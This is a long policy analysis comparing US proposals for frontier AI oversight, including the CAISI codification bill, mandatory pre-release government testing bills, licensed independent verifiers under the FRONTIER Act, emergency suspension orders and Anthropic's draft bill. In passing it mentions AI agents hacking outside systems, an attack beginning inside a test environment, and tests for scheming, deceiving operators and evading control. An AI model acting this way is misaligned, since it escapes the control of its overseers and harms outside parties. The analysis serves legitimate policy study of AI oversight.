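The Senate bill drew an unusually wide range of supporters. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, includes endorsements from trade associations such as TechNet and the Business Software Alliance, and from Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaign for safeguards. Sponsors choose which statements go into a press release, so it is weak evidence of how many people had doubts. But the endorsements do show that a voluntary centre appeals to groups that would probably disagree about a compulsory one.

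The better arguments for writing the centre into law concern expertise. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation described CAISI as the government's core in-house capacity for measuring frontier systems. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association pointed to NIST's technical knowledge and its standing abroad. Any later mandate would need people who know how to test models, and building such a team takes years. If Congress wrote the centre into law now, a future law could add powers to a working institution instead of having to create one.

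People who favour codifying CAISI may want rather different offices. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, also supports codification, but he said at the same hearing as Obernolte that the centre should concentrate on what NIST is "really good at", meaning standards. Such a centre might publish excellent test methods but seldom test a company's new model itself. Obernolte's bill gives testing much more weight.

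H.R. 9363 would have helped with only some of the centre's troubles in 2026. It would have stopped the department from closing the centre and, by fixing its name in law, made the latest renaming harder. It would not have stopped the dismissal of a director within days. Because publication is optional under the bill, it would not have kept the safety reports coming either. The reported request that staff answer informally to the White House might even have been easier to defend, since the bill lets the director send assessments there.

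Critics quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) were discussing the current arrangements, but several of their objections also apply to the bill. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that officials should explain such decisions in public, which H.R. 9363 leaves to the director's discretion. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing plays when the largest companies are also being encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outside evaluators.

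One answer to Koepke is that a government tester can use classified knowledge of threats, so its results are useful even when a company has hired its own evaluator. But it would still need the company's invitation, and a developer with something to hide has the most reason not to invite it.

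## Proposals for compulsory government testing before release

Several proposals would require developers to submit their most advanced models for government testing before release, so testers would no longer need an invitation. Under these proposals, once a model crosses a threshold set in law, based on, for example, the amount of computing used to train it or its ability to do dangerous things, the developer must give a government body access to it, usually along with some documents. That body tests the model, in most versions by a deadline. Depending on the proposal, the developer might then have to publish the findings or adopt the recommended safeguards, or might have no further obligations.

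In the worked example, the developer reported that its model solved 10 hacking tasks, below the threshold of 12. Government testers would probably find before release that it solves 13 or 14. The developer could not avoid the testing by declining to sign an agreement. The proposals differ mainly in what the developer would have to do after such a finding.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published a plan for federal law on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the executive order. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the centre has enough expertise and staff. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then judge the risk of the system as the public would use it. Thresholds set in advance would determine which later versions need a new evaluation.

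CAISI could recommend mitigations but not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. In the example, the public would learn that the government's score was 14 and the developer's was 10, which H.R. 9363 would not guarantee.

Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of people, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* later argued that CAISI could help safety policy focus more on preventing harm and rely less on accountability afterwards. An evaluator that cannot delay a release would probably do little to bring about that shift unless companies usually took its advice.

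### Bills that restrict release

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler announced in September and introduced on 10 November 2026, would assign this testing to the NSA. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to provide access to covered models, and information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA.

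The reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before deployment, which makes this a much stronger check than OpenAI's. But if the government did not finish in time, the developer could deploy anyway.

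Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The clearance argument is good for weapons and cyberattacks, where the best evidence about what adversaries can already do may be secret. It is weaker for a model's tendency to deceive its operators, which private testers can study without classified information. The reviews as described would cover neither deception nor AI self-improvement, so they would leave out a category of OpenAI's framework.

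The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, covers a wider range of risks. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a programme in the Energy Department, which already runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. It would have to start within 90 days of enactment and would study the likelihood of risks including loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure, misuse by foreign adversaries and "scheming behavior". Its testers would try to break a model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those they expect attackers to use.

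Any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work) and architecture details. Nobody could deploy a covered model, including by releasing it as open source, unless its developer was complying. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

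A year of fines at the minimum rate would come to $365 million, nearly three quarters of the $500 million in annual revenue at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin. A far larger developer might be able to absorb that. The outright ban is probably the greater deterrent, but it applies only to developers that do not take part, so one that handed over everything could apparently release a model that did badly in the tests. The department would send the developer a risk report and use the results in a plan for permanent oversight, which it would submit to Congress within 360 days and update every year. The plan could propose licensing, and the department would also have to develop options "including potential nationalization" if the evidence suggested that superintelligence was likely. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

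Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after the summer's incidents in which AI agents hacked into outside systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the election, and Trump called the idea that AI might take over the world a hoax. Johnson's objection will no longer be an obstacle when the new Democratic majorities take over in January, but Trump's will.

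### Warner's bill and Cantwell's principles

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced two bills with similar names on 21 July 2026. The Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, is his proposal for pre-release testing. His SAFE AI Act has the same short title as the House discussion draft, but it addresses AI-generated child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026).

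The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it, including the weights, configuration files and any software needed to run it. With the weights, testers could remove the model's safeguards and run hacking tasks that the public version would refuse. Operators of critical infrastructure could also test the model against their own systems in a secure environment before its public release.

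Warner's office calls this a "mandatory secure testing environment", but the bill would only require developers to give the NSA access. The NSA would share "voluntary security guidance", which the developer could ignore. The bill sets no deadline for the guidance, and a developer that gave access on time could apparently release on day 22 without having received any. A developer that withheld access would face fines of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the guidance. Before suing, the attorney general would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access.

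The bill's trigger could cause more trouble. It covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in NIST would develop a way to decide which capabilities count. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it, and before release that is normally the developer. The bill therefore relies on the kind of threshold determination that a government test is supposed to check. In the worked example, a developer that had tested badly could conclude in good faith that its model fell outside the law and never submit it. The NIST director could refer the case to the attorney general, but only after the model was on the market.

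A computing trigger avoids this because a developer knows roughly how many operations it has used before anyone tests the model. But better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing. Hawley and Blumenthal would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which is a slow way to keep up with the technology. Drafters could combine the two triggers, with a computing threshold that applies automatically and a power to add smaller models that show particular capabilities.

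Senator Maria Cantwell published a broader proposal in October 2026, consisting of six principles without bill text. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would write safety standards for frontier models, with closer review of models that have dangerous capabilities or can improve themselves in ways that might bypass controls. Government and third-party testers would examine covered models continuously. Independent auditors would confirm that developers met the federal standards, and MeriTalk reports that they would do this before release. Developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents.

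An aide to Cantwell suggested that testing whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national-security expertise, while a private tester might be well suited to checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. The aide also said that the enforcement mechanism would be worked out in negotiations and might include civil or criminal penalties. Cantwell's position has changed considerably in the eight months since February, when she co-sponsored S. 3952, the bill for a voluntary standards centre. If she chairs the Commerce Committee next year, her principles could matter more than some of the finished bills, but it is too early to say what they would require.

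The main features of the five proposals compare as follows.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | American AI Security Act | Risk Evaluation Act | Warner's S. 5061 | Cantwell's principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | CAISI | NSA | Energy Department | NSA's AI Security Center | Government and private testers |
| Trigger | "Most capable" models, threshold undefined | Covered foundation models, at first release or after substantial modification | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | High performance at tasks that pose serious risks | Models subject to new NIST standards |
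| Materials owed | Not specified | Model access, information on training, safety tests and deployment plans | Code, training data, weights and architecture, on request | Weights, configuration files and software to run the model | Access that testers and auditors need |
| Clock | Deadline set by statute, length undecided | 30 days, plus up to 30 | None reported | Access 21 days before release, no deadline for guidance | Continuous testing, no deadline proposed |
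| Default when time runs out | Developer may release | Developer may release | None reported | Developer may release after 21 days | Undecided |
| Power to stop release | None | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | Ban if the developer does not participate | None based on results, fines for withholding access | Undecided |

### What happens when the evaluator is overloaded

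The most detailed criticism of OpenAI's deadline came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Its provision-by-provision commentary, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which takes its title from the blueprint, argues that the scheme "binds least when capacity is thinnest". If CAISI has too few staff to finish by the deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. Khan considers this the reverse of ordinary precaution.

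Suppose the evaluator has two teams, each team needs 30 days per model, and five developers each submit a model on the same day. With a 30-day limit and automatic release, the teams would finish two models and the other three would be released untested. With the American AI Security Act's extra 30 days, they would finish four and one would be released untested. If no model could be released until its test was complete, the teams would test all five, but the last developer would wait 90 days because the government had hired too few people.

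Developers could also game an automatic release, for example by submitting when several rivals were about to, or by handing over documents late in the period. A law could deal with late documents by starting the period only when the submission is complete. Simultaneous submissions are harder to prevent, since companies often have good reasons to release at about the same time.

Khan suggests either funding the evaluator to match its workload or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. Gottheimer and Lawler later proposed something close to the second option, although their bill still ends in automatic release after 60 days. The first option would require a large funding increase. CAISI has $10 million a year, while Khan estimates that the draft Great American AI Act implied about $100 million. Khan considers computing a fairly small part of the cost, because testing a finished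 model takes far less of it than training one. Secure facilities for classified work are harder to get, as are experts, whom AI companies also want to hire.

Under OpenAI's design, a weak evaluator would also free developers from testing because the duty begins only once CAISI has the capacity, and the blueprint does not say who would certify that it does. An administration that opposed compulsory testing could keep the centre small so that the duty never began. Khan adds that the blueprint would have Congress preempt state frontier-safety laws. OpenAI says this should happen with the federal framework "in place", but if Congress passed everything in a single act, SB 53 could lose effect years before the federal tests began. A clause delaying preemption until CAISI had completed a set number of evaluations would reduce this risk.

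### Who should decide on release

Khan also criticizes the evaluator's lack of power to block a release. Without that power, the blueprint in practice amounts to a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule. Khan thinks publicity before release and liability afterwards may be enough for most of the risks it covers. They are least convincing for a catastrophe, because a developer could still release the model after a warning was published, and a lawsuit would not undo the harm. Under Anthropic's proposal of June 2026, by contrast, the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

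There is still a reasonable case for leaving the decision with developers. Khan accepts that this avoids placing a single government censor between a company and the public, and calls that a legitimate value. OpenAI argues that several sources of expertise are better than one gatekeeper, and that developers learn from releasing models in stages. OpenAI's obvious commercial interest in that conclusion is a reason to examine the argument more closely, but does not make it wrong.

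OpenAI's position has a stronger basis in the state of the science than in the company's own interest. There is no agreed method for measuring AI self-improvement or loss of control, and tests against even a well-studied threshold can be inconclusive. A government that could block a model on such evidence would sometimes block a safe one. It would also have reason to be cautious, since officials are blamed for a disaster they allowed and get little credit for a useful product they let through. If a test turns out to be bad, a recommendation that the developer must answer in public is easier to correct than a block.

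The weakness in this case is that the government already stops releases, with no agreed test or deadline. The Commerce Department withdrew its export controls on Anthropic's models at the end of June 2026 but reserved the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By then a legal technology company had sued, and members of both parties had asked for the legal basis. In August five Democratic senators complained that oversight of new models was unpredictable and opaque (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Developers might well prefer a blocking power with published criteria and a 60-day limit. But a statute would protect them only if it also prevented the administration from using export controls to get around the limit, and none of the five proposals is reported to do so.

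An earlier bill in Congress, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of December 2024, would have set a stricter limit on release. It would have created a review office and prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

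A temporary hold seems the most defensible compromise. The evaluator could delay a release for a fixed period if it found a specific danger and gave its reasons in writing, but it would need a court's approval to go further. This would give the government time to act on findings like the 14 in the example without giving it general power over new models. A hold would do little good if the evaluator could not test the model, so it depends on solving the capacity problem first.

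### What a test of the model leaves unchecked

All five proposals would help with threshold checks, because the testers would get their own score. If the testers also test the model with its safeguards on, as OpenAI proposes, they can learn something about whether those safeguards work, which is part of an adequacy review.

However, most commitments in a safety framework concern the developer's conduct, which a test of the model cannot reveal. For example, testing an OpenAI model would not show whether the company's Safety Advisory Group had met to review the model's evaluation results.

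A test before public release also comes too late to check safeguards that should have been in place during development, such as those OpenAI wants for a Critical model. The July attack on Hugging Face began inside a test environment, where a duty triggered by public release would not have applied. OpenAI concedes in its blueprint that evaluations triggered by deployment may not give governments enough visibility. It proposes adding periodic assessments of security, monitoring and powerful models in internal use, carried out by private organisations that CAISI certifies. A release test also provides little evidence about whether developers keep commitments to monitor a model afterwards. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted by Biometric Update, called testing before deployment "important, but it is not enough" and urged lawmakers to add reporting of harmful events.

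The materials that developers must hand over could help show whether they followed their frameworks. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would receive information about safety tests, which might show that a developer allowed only one attempt per task when its framework promised ten. But the NSA would be looking for dangerous capabilities and would apparently have no duty to compare the tests with the framework. Warner's list of materials covers only what is needed to run the model. Cantwell's auditors would check compliance with federal standards, which might not require a developer to follow its own framework.

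OpenAI's proposal is the only one of the five that explicitly provides for a check on the framework itself. A large developer would hire an independent auditor each year to review its internal controls, its governance and how it had implemented its framework. A private firm paid by the developer would thus check compliance, while the government tested the model. Congress could link the two checks by adding test logs and the internal safety committee's report to the materials due before release, and by requiring the evaluator to state whether the logs and report match the published framework. This would add a modest amount of paperwork for the developer, but the testers would need colleagues who know how to audit it.

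## Proposals for government licensing of private verifiers

A government can place its own auditors inside leading AI developers or approve private organisations to do the work. Two House texts from 2026 would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers, which the drafters call independent verification organizations (IVOs). The largest developers would have to retain an IVO and open their records to it.

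Obernolte and Trahan published the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), and it drops the draft's provisions on jobs, schools and research. The bill keeps much of the draft's wording on verifiers but gives the licensing to a different official and changes the consequences of a verifier's findings.

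### CAISI as the licensing body

Under the June draft, CAISI would leave NIST and become a regulator. An organisation applying for a licence would submit a plan for testing whether a developer complies with its framework, and whether the framework and the safeguards behind it are good enough. CAISI could grant the licence only if it found that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate.

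Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain a licensed verifier within a year of enactment, and every six months after that. The verifier would carry out a compliance check and an adequacy review and send its report to CAISI. Within 30 days, the developer would file a reply that includes the verifier's signed opinion on whether the planned fixes were sufficient. If a developer's failure to comply with the verification rules created an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have seven days to refer the matter to the attorney general, who could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

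The scheme would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Since it allows a year before the first audit, there would be time for about four rounds of audits.

The draft also contained a clause that might have stopped it from working. Like H.R. 9363, it barred governments from using information that a "covered entity" shared with CAISI to regulate that entity's related activities. Covered entities included organisations able to "develop or evaluate" advanced AI, which describes verifiers as well as developers. A developer could have argued that its test logs counted as shared information, so CAISI could not act on them. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, because the same section told CAISI to refer audit findings to the attorney general. The FRONTIER Act contains no such bar.

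### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors: Trahan, Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin, and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill does not mention CAISI. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, to write the rules and license the verifiers.

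Obernolte's H.R. 9363 would keep the centre as a voluntary evaluator without regulatory powers, so he may want to separate the regulator from the tester. That separation has some merit, since a company may speak more freely to testers who cannot fine it. But the Under Secretary would then have to judge verifiers' testing methods without a testing staff, unless the centre lent some of its own.

The bill has three tiers of coverage, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending figures include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

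| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Public report on each new model, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Published framework, annual compliance audit, registration with the Under Secretary |
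| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Franklin said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a company enters a higher tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion over three years but kept its models in-house and sold almost nothing would not even have to publish a framework. The public would know less about it than about its competitors, even if it were further along.

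The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods produced dangerous models using fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

### Minimum rules for frameworks

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would have to review them at least once a year. The requirements would have to cover, among other things, how a developer sets its risk thresholds, assesses models against them, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects its weights from theft. The June draft allowed the Commerce Department to set minimum quality standards but did not require it to.

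The bill's definition of catastrophic risk might also force some companies to widen their frameworks. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Such an incident with 200 deaths would count under the bill but might fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths.

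### The annual compliance audit

Within a year of enactment, and every year after that, a large frontier developer would have to hire an outside auditor to check compliance with its published framework. The auditor would not need a licence. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not tie the fee to the result.

The auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work. The developer could insist on review at its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

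The bill obliges large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so if this audit found that a company ran one attempt per task where its framework promised ten, it would document a breach of federal law. The attorney general, or a state attorney general who had signed up to receive reports, could seek up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost up to $365 million, which is about 22% of average annual revenue for a company just reaching the top tier and less than 2% for one earning $20 billion a year.

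Bullock considers Illinois's audit law well designed but doubts that it can guarantee a working system. Its requirements, such as "demonstrated competence", are vague, and the state lacks the capacity to turn them into detailed rules. Because developers hire and pay their own auditors, he expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He thought the June draft could avoid this because CAISI would license the auditors and write rules for them. The FRONTIER Act, however, moves the compliance check back outside the licensing system. It describes the auditor in nearly the same words as the Illinois law and gives the Under Secretary no express power to set auditors' qualifications, so the same worry applies to it.

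Redactions could further weaken the audit. The attorney general would see only the redacted report, and developers could redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", where many breaches of a safety framework would occur. The Under Secretary would probably see the full text, because another clause requires developers to send that office unredacted copies of whatever they redact. But the auditor has no express duty to report a breach except in the audit report, so enforcement depends on officials reading it closely.

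### The licensed verifier's assessment

For very large developers, the bill adds an adequacy review by a licensed verifier. The verifier would assess the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and the assessment would include risks from models that the company uses only internally. Including those models would fill a gap in the proposals for testing before release, which would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face.

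The verifier would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft that the government had not seen. If new evidence undermined an earlier conclusion, the verifier would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. These provisions largely address Brundage and colleagues' concern that an audit can go out of date within weeks.

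Developers would have to give the verifier unredacted materials and access to staff and systems on request. They could impose security protocols, but only ones "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The June draft also let developers impose "access limitations", a provision the FRONTIER Act removes. The verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on its access.

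The bill gives adequacy reviewers the standard they have lacked. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is better than having the verifier copy industry practice, but it is a loose standard for very profitable products.

Suppose a model will produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes easily. Now suppose a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss to $100 million. The safeguard would reduce expected losses by 45 times its cost, but a literal reading of the definition would not require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The Under Secretary might be able to correct this when setting minimum requirements for assessments, but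 it would be safer for the statute to include a test of whether further precautions are worth their cost.

The bill also seems to contain a drafting error. The developer's follow-up report must summarise the verifier's "determination regarding the developer's conformance" with its framework, but the list of what the verifier must assess no longer includes conformance. The June draft included both requirements. The verifier would probably make the determination anyway, so the largest developers would have their compliance checked by a verifier that could lose its licence.

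### Gaining and losing a licence

The licensing test is much the same as in the June draft. It requires the Under Secretary to find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate to "ensure" acceptable safeguards. Nobody could honestly make that finding if the test is taken literally, because the science does not support it. In practice, officials would have to settle for a plan that seemed better than the alternatives.

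If the regulator approved verifiers' testing plans, different verifiers could use different methods and update them without waiting for new regulations. The regulator would not have to set a single test that developers then learn to pass. It would still need experts who can judge the plans, so licensing would reduce the government's need for expertise but not remove it.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the verifier's plan proved misleading or its methods became obsolete, or if the verifier lost its independence or departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception where the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to implement. The June draft had no such exception,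 so a verifier could have lost its licence because a client ignored good advice. The exception makes it safest for a verifier to put its criticisms in writing.

The duty to retain a verifier would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take on a client, or 90 days after a developer entered the top tier, whichever was later. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and the first licence followed a year later, developers would have until July 2029 to retain a verifier, and the first reports might not arrive until the end of that year.

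This condition solves a problem in the June draft, which could have required developers to hire licensed verifiers before any existed. But the bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence. An Under Secretary who opposed the scheme could issue the regulations on time and then reject every applicant as unqualified, so the duty to hire a verifier would never take effect. OpenAI's blueprint has a similar flaw, because its testing duty would not apply until CAISI has enough capacity.

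The trigger could also come too early. Licensing one verifier would start the one-year deadline for every very large developer, even if that verifier could take only one client. If no other verifier were licensed within the year, most of the developers would be in breach through no fault of their own, and the bill has no provision for that. The Under Secretary could avoid the problem by licensing several verifiers around the same time. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on whether there are enough verifiers to meet demand.

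Verifiers could subcontract parts of an assessment but would remain fully responsible for it. Accounting firms could then pair with evaluation firms, as Homewood and colleagues suggest.

### What happens after a bad report

Bullock's main objection to the June draft's audit provisions was that they left unclear what would happen if a developer's safeguards were inadequate. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire a verifier or refusing it access, but a company that hired a verifier and gave it access might not have to do anything meaningful about its recommendations. He reported that Trahan's office was open to fixing this.

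The FRONTIER Act would also set deadlines for responding to an assessment. After receiving one, the developer would have 14 days to describe the corrective actions it had taken or planned to take. The verifier would then have seven days to state whether those actions were adequate. By day 30, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a report that included the verifier's opinion, and to publish a redacted copy of the assessment.

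In the worked example's last case, the threshold of 12 is too high because a model that solves ten tasks can already break into a small hospital's network. A licensed verifier could point this out and recommend a threshold of 8. The developer could reply that it disagreed and planned no change, and the verifier could call that reply inadequate. The public would see the verifier's original criticism, subject to redactions, but nobody would have to publish the developer's reply or the verifier's opinion of it. That opinion would go to the Under Secretary, who could order another assessment. The bill does not clearly require the developer to lower the threshold.

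A developer would take a greater risk by lying in the follow-up report than by refusing to make a fix. A material misrepresentation in the report would carry the same penalty of up to $1 million a day, so a developer that promised a fix it didn't intend to make would be breaking the law. If a promise later became inaccurate, the verifier would have to report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

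The bill calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". One could read this as letting the Under Secretary make a verifier's recommendations binding. But the phrase appears in a list of rules about licensing and overseeing verifiers, so a court might conclude that it concerns corrective action by the verifiers themselves. The June draft contained the same phrase, and Bullock doubted that courts would accept an ambitious reading of such general rulemaking powers. The bill therefore answers his objection only in part, mainly by letting the government stop a model in the most urgent cases.

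### Emergency orders

If a verifier determined that a model's lack of acceptable safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could use this power on any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, even without a verifier's referral.

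The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on current facts.

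For example, suppose a verifier reaches its conclusion on 1 March, refers the matter on 4 March, and the Secretary issues a provisional order on 5 March. The order lapses on 19 April at the latest. If the developer requests a hearing on 8 March, the Secretary must decide by 7 April, and the order lapses a week after that decision unless a final order replaces it. A final order issued on 19 April would run until 18 July.

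At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so an official's preliminary judgement could keep a model off the market for more than six weeks. Once the order was final, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

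Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators would face up to ten years in prison. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by releasing a lightly altered copy.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the use of export controls against models, which none of the proposals for compulsory testing is known to do. Officials could still restrict a model by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign competitor. To challenge the restriction, the developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

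How easily a bad report could lead to an emergency order depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm, the definition could cover a model that poses a serious risk today even if the harm is years away. On that reading, the Secretary could act on many ordinary findings of inadequate safeguards. A court might instead give "imminent" its everyday meaning and expect evidence that the harm was close.

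The hospital example would probably fall outside either reading, because an attack on one small hospital might well injure fewer than 50 people. Congress could cover such cases by letting the Under Secretary make a verifier's recommendation binding after a hearing, with fines for ignoring it. This power would be much milder than shutting down a model, and officials might use it more readily.

### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

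Anthropic published a proposal for a federal law, the Advanced AI Framework, in June 2026. Politico, citing three people with knowledge of the effort, reported that by October the company's representatives were privately showing lawmakers a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* carries a Reuters account of that report. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill reflects the June framework. The bill's text is not public, so any comparison with the FRONTIER Act is provisional.

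The June framework would cover developers of very large models if they have annual AI revenue above $500 million or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would therefore cover a secretive laboratory with high spending and no sales, which the FRONTIER Act misses.

Under the draft bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. Registration is usually a lighter requirement than a licence, and nothing in the reports suggests that Commerce would approve an evaluator's methods in advance.

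Under Anthropic's proposal, as reported, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start when the verifier reaches its conclusion. If an evaluator discovered the danger in the second week of a two-month review, the 72 hours in Anthropic's proposal would not start for several more weeks.

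Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and the draft would prohibit other agencies from suspending one. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and meet the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. This power seems considerably narrower than the blocking power Khan described in the June framework.

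| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of verifiers | Licence from CAISI | Licence from the Under Secretary, none for compliance auditors | Registration with Commerce |
| Regular checks | Compliance and adequacy, every six months | Compliance yearly, adequacy at least every six months | Periodic evaluation of developer and models |
| Urgent referral | To the attorney general within 7 days | To the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours | To Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
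| Who can halt a model | Nobody, by express power | Commerce Secretary, with court review after a final order | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |

Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from an official acting on weak evidence or for political reasons. Anthropic had a direct interest in this after the government forced it to withdraw its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Judges can act within days in an emergency, but the government would have to convince a generalist court while the model was still running. Given the evidence a verifier is likely to have, I expect the FRONTIER Act's order to be easier to obtain and to misuse.

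Bullock called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

### Support, objections and prospects

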